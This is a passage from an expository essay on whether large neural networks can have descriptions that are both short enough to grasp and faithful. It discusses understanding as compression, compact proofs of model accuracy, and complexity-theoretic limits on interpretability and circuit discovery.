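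Gao proposes pursuing completeness with measures of success that start loose and become stricter as methods improve. This makes progress toward that ambitious aim easier to assess, because researchers can check whether scores are rising. But he and his colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may carry out complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lindsey and colleagues already suspect something similar of Haiku. They found that even for fairly simple prompts, only an overwhelmingly large graph seemed to describe its workings faithfully.

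## Whether a faithful description can be short enough to grasp

Nobody could keep in mind a graph as large as Haiku seems to require. If understanding something largely means having a short description from which one can recover much more, then people could understand a large network only if it has a description that is both short and faithful.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. In Wilkenfeld's example, students who have just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite more facts about logic than their teacher, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher understands logic better because he remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild the proofs from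 them, whereas a student who has memorised a proof word for word can't work out a line he forgets. Gambhir and colleagues similarly liken a model's interpretability to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Description length makes the idea precise. For an account M of some data D,

total length = L(M) + L(D|M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the account, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down what the account leaves unexplained. The account compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is less than the length of the data written out in full.

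Take the dairy's network, which says of each carton whether it will sour early, and let the data be the network's own predictions. One account says that the network answers "yes" for cartons delivered on a Monday. It takes 50 bits and is wrong about 2 percent of the predictions. A longer account, which also covers temperature and fat content, takes 600 bits and is always right. To correct a mistake in the short account, we write down the carton's number, which takes 10 bits if there are 1,000 cartons and 14 if there are 10,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

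| Account | Bits for 1,000 cartons | Bits for 10,000 cartons |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every prediction | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The short account | 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 | 50 + 200 × 14 = 2,850 |
| The long account | 600 | 600 |

For 1,000 cartons, the short account plus its exceptions is shorter than the long account. For 10,000, the long account is shorter, because its length stays the same while the number of exceptions to the short one grows. The network's weights also describe its predictions exactly, but 5,000 weights at 16 bits each would take 80,000 bits, far more than the list.

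The total doesn't tell us which account a person can grasp. The dairy's staff might easily remember the short account and look up the exceptions, but never manage to keep the long one in their heads. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, allow for this by giving the length of the account its own weight, λ:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

For 10,000 cartons with λ at 10, the short account scores 2,800 + 500 = 3,300 and the long one scores 6,000. The short one wins again, as it does whenever λ is above about 5.

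Queloz and Beckmann think people prefer short accounts partly because memory is limited and partly for social reasons. An expert has to show others quickly that she can be trusted, and a teacher has to pass on what she knows. Training that rewards only accurate prediction involves neither pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to produce models that predict well but are too complex to communicate.

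A large λ does not make the short account any more faithful, however, and it still gets 200 predictions wrong.

### Short codes that people cannot use

The main objection to these accounts is that a description can be short and still be useless to a person. Paul Humphreys gave an example from logic in 1993. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes

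(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

Jean Nicod even reduced the axioms of this logic to one. The result is extremely compact, but hardly anyone could reason with it.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that this shortens L(M) without reducing the total description length, because ordinary statements become much longer and L(D|M) grows. They add that the stroke does help people who want to understand the structure of logic itself.

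This reply doesn't cover every short description. A few pages of training code, with the starting value for the random number generator, could in principle reproduce every weight in Nanda and colleagues' addition network. That description is short and complete, but nobody could tell from reading it that the network adds by rotating around a circle.

Wilkenfeld's better answer is that a description counts only if the person can unpack it herself. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that makes predictions does not understand much. This requirement brings the account close to de Regt and Dieks's test, and Wilkenfeld says that unpacking often involves recognising a theory's consequences. But it also means that how graspable a description is depends on how much work it takes to use, as well as on its length.

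A short code may also fail to help people understand what it describes. Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but could not have predicted where Venus would be next. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that "comprehension is compression". On their view, people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts are connected, and this understanding lets them compress the data. Similarly, a program may shrink the file containing a network's weights by exploiting repeated digits, without revealing anything about how the network works.

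### Proving how accurate a network is

One way to test whether a short account is faithful is to try to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

The mechanism turned out to be simple. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, then 40 gets about 3.4², or 12, times as much attention as 38, and the network outputs 40.

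Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof combines an argument that holds for any network of this design with a calculation on one network's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where the account didn't describe some part of the network, they had to assume the worst case for that part.

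The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, and someone with no idea how the network works could carry it out.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network consists of separate paths, one that determines where to attend, one that copies, and one that bypasses attention. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the network has to output 40 despite interference from the smaller numbers. The last number, 25, is treated separately because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right on simpler inputs that keep 40 and 25 but have only one other number, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, then it is provably right on the original too. Roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers can't interfere more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, and there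 are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these, each in a few versions.

The shortest proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They rely on the finding that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
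| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick deals with a common weakness of short proofs, which is that they assume the worst about each part of a network separately. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and 1 to the right answer's score on some inputs, and 1 and 5 on others. The sum is always 6, but such a proof can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who knows that the second part's contribution is predictable can add its average to the first part before looking for the worst case, and recover the 6. In the real networks, this doubled the accuracy the researchers could prove, with about the same amount of calculation.

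### Why a shorter proof suggests more understanding

Gross and colleagues treat a shorter proof as a sign of more understanding because anyone who skips part of the calculation needs a reason to think that is safe. To check this, they counted the values someone would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour fully if a proof's assumptions were correct. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof that takes three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave 4,000 to 8,000. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values to measure.

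The researchers could not shorten the part of the calculation that deals with copying, and did not know in detail how the network copies. Among proofs of equal length, those for networks that fitted the account more closely tended to guarantee higher accuracy. So in this case a proof's length reflects how much of the network the account covers, and the tightness of its guarantee reflects how faithful the account is.

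People can grasp the general argument of a proof, but not a calculation with two million steps. The length of the calculation shows how much the argument leaves to arithmetic. A low guarantee can also make an account look worse than it is. The rule "Attend to the largest number and copy it" gives the right answer every time, and the networks agree with it on nearly every input. The proof guarantees only 70 percent accuracy because it must allow for many small unexplained effects all pushing the same way.

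That problem grows with the number of parts. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. If so, a short account of a large network could be right in practice without being much use in a proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

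*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method by turning rival explanations of those networks into proofs. The newest explanation gave higher guarantees from shorter proofs than the earlier ones. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between explanations that sound equally good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

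*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the idea to the hidden units of networks that add. Together these units estimate the area under a curve, much as a student does by adding up thin strips. Checking the units on every input takes about

n × h × d

operations, where n is the number of inputs, h the number of hidden units, and d the number of values going in and out of the layer. The paper aims for a check that takes only about h × d + n, since nobody can avoid reading each weight once. With 12,769 inputs, 512 hidden units and 128 values, this would reduce 837 million operations to 78,000.

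### Questions that are easy for some models and hard for others

Researchers can find accounts like these by hand for small networks. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, bears on whether a computer could do the same for large ones. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used it to compare models whose inputs and outputs are all "yes" or "no". They count one kind of model as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if that question belongs to an easier class for it. The classes are:

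- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a completed sudoku. For problems in coNP, it can quickly check a counterexample that shows the answer is "no".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step. They typically ask whether some choice works whatever else happens.
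- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that no computer can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, the limit that defines P. The table shows the results for decision trees, linear models and networks with hidden layers.

| Question about a decision | Trees | Linear models | Networks |
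|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs settle it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Suppose a linear model gives an applicant 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for four "yes" answers and accepts anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who answers "yes" to all four has 11 points. To find the fewest answers that must change for her to be rejected, we remove the largest scores first. Without the 5 she still has 6 points, and without the 3 as well she has only 3, so two answers must change. The 5 and the 3 also guarantee acceptance whatever the other answers are, since they add up to 8. However many inputs there are, we can find both the fewest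 changes that lead to rejection and the fewest answers that guarantee acceptance by sorting the scores.

No such shortcut works for networks in general, because a network can reproduce any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". The unit max(0, 1 − a) computes "not". A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, and the puzzle has a solution if some combination of inputs makes the network output 1. Trying every combination at a billion per second would take 13 days for 50 inputs and about 40 trillion years for 100.

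The table mostly supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret, but not for every question. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision is hard even for a tree. Exact counting is hard for linear models, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently for them but not, under standard assumptions, for networks. Using a finer classification and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues also found that the first question is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. They don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to the overall logic of a model.

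### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked a similar question about the inside of a network. Researchers often want a small circuit that produces the network's output on its own. Deciding whether there is a circuit of at most a given size that does this for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both problems remain hard even for networks with few layers.

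Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one whose size ratio to the smallest is as close to one as we like. Nor can an efficient method find the smallest circuit with high probability for every network.

Some weaker goals are achievable. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it produces the right output and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes that output. A simple way to find one is to remove units from the network one at a time until the output changes. The last unit removed is the breaking point, and the circuit consists of that unit and all the units that remain. This takes at most one run of the network per unit, but the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing useful.

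A popular automatic method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also removes one part at a time and keeps the change if it does little harm. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. This would explain why such circuits often include superfluous parts and why a circuit that works on the test examples may fail on other inputs.

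### What hardness leaves open

These worst-case results imply that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient method will find the smallest circuit in every possible network, but they leave open whether any particular network is hard to explain. Networks are not trained to encode difficult puzzles, and training may give them structure that makes the search easier, as it did with the addition networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far counts against it, because automatic methods give such inconsistent results. Accepting a circuit that only approximates the network's output might also make the problem easier, but they leave this for future work.

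A description may exist even if it is very hard to find, and it may be easy to use once found, as with the networks that multiply modulo a prime.

Yet many functions have no short description. Eight yes-or-no inputs can occur in 256 combinations, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible functions from them to a yes-or-no output. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost none of these functions can be described that briefly. A rare exception is the function that outputs "yes" exactly when an odd number of inputs are "yes". Chirimuuta could therefore be right that a neuron's response to natural scenes has no simple description, but this depends on the neuron and can't be determined from complexity theory. Researchers can show that a network has a short, faithful description by finding one, but many failed attempts would be only weak evidence that none exists.
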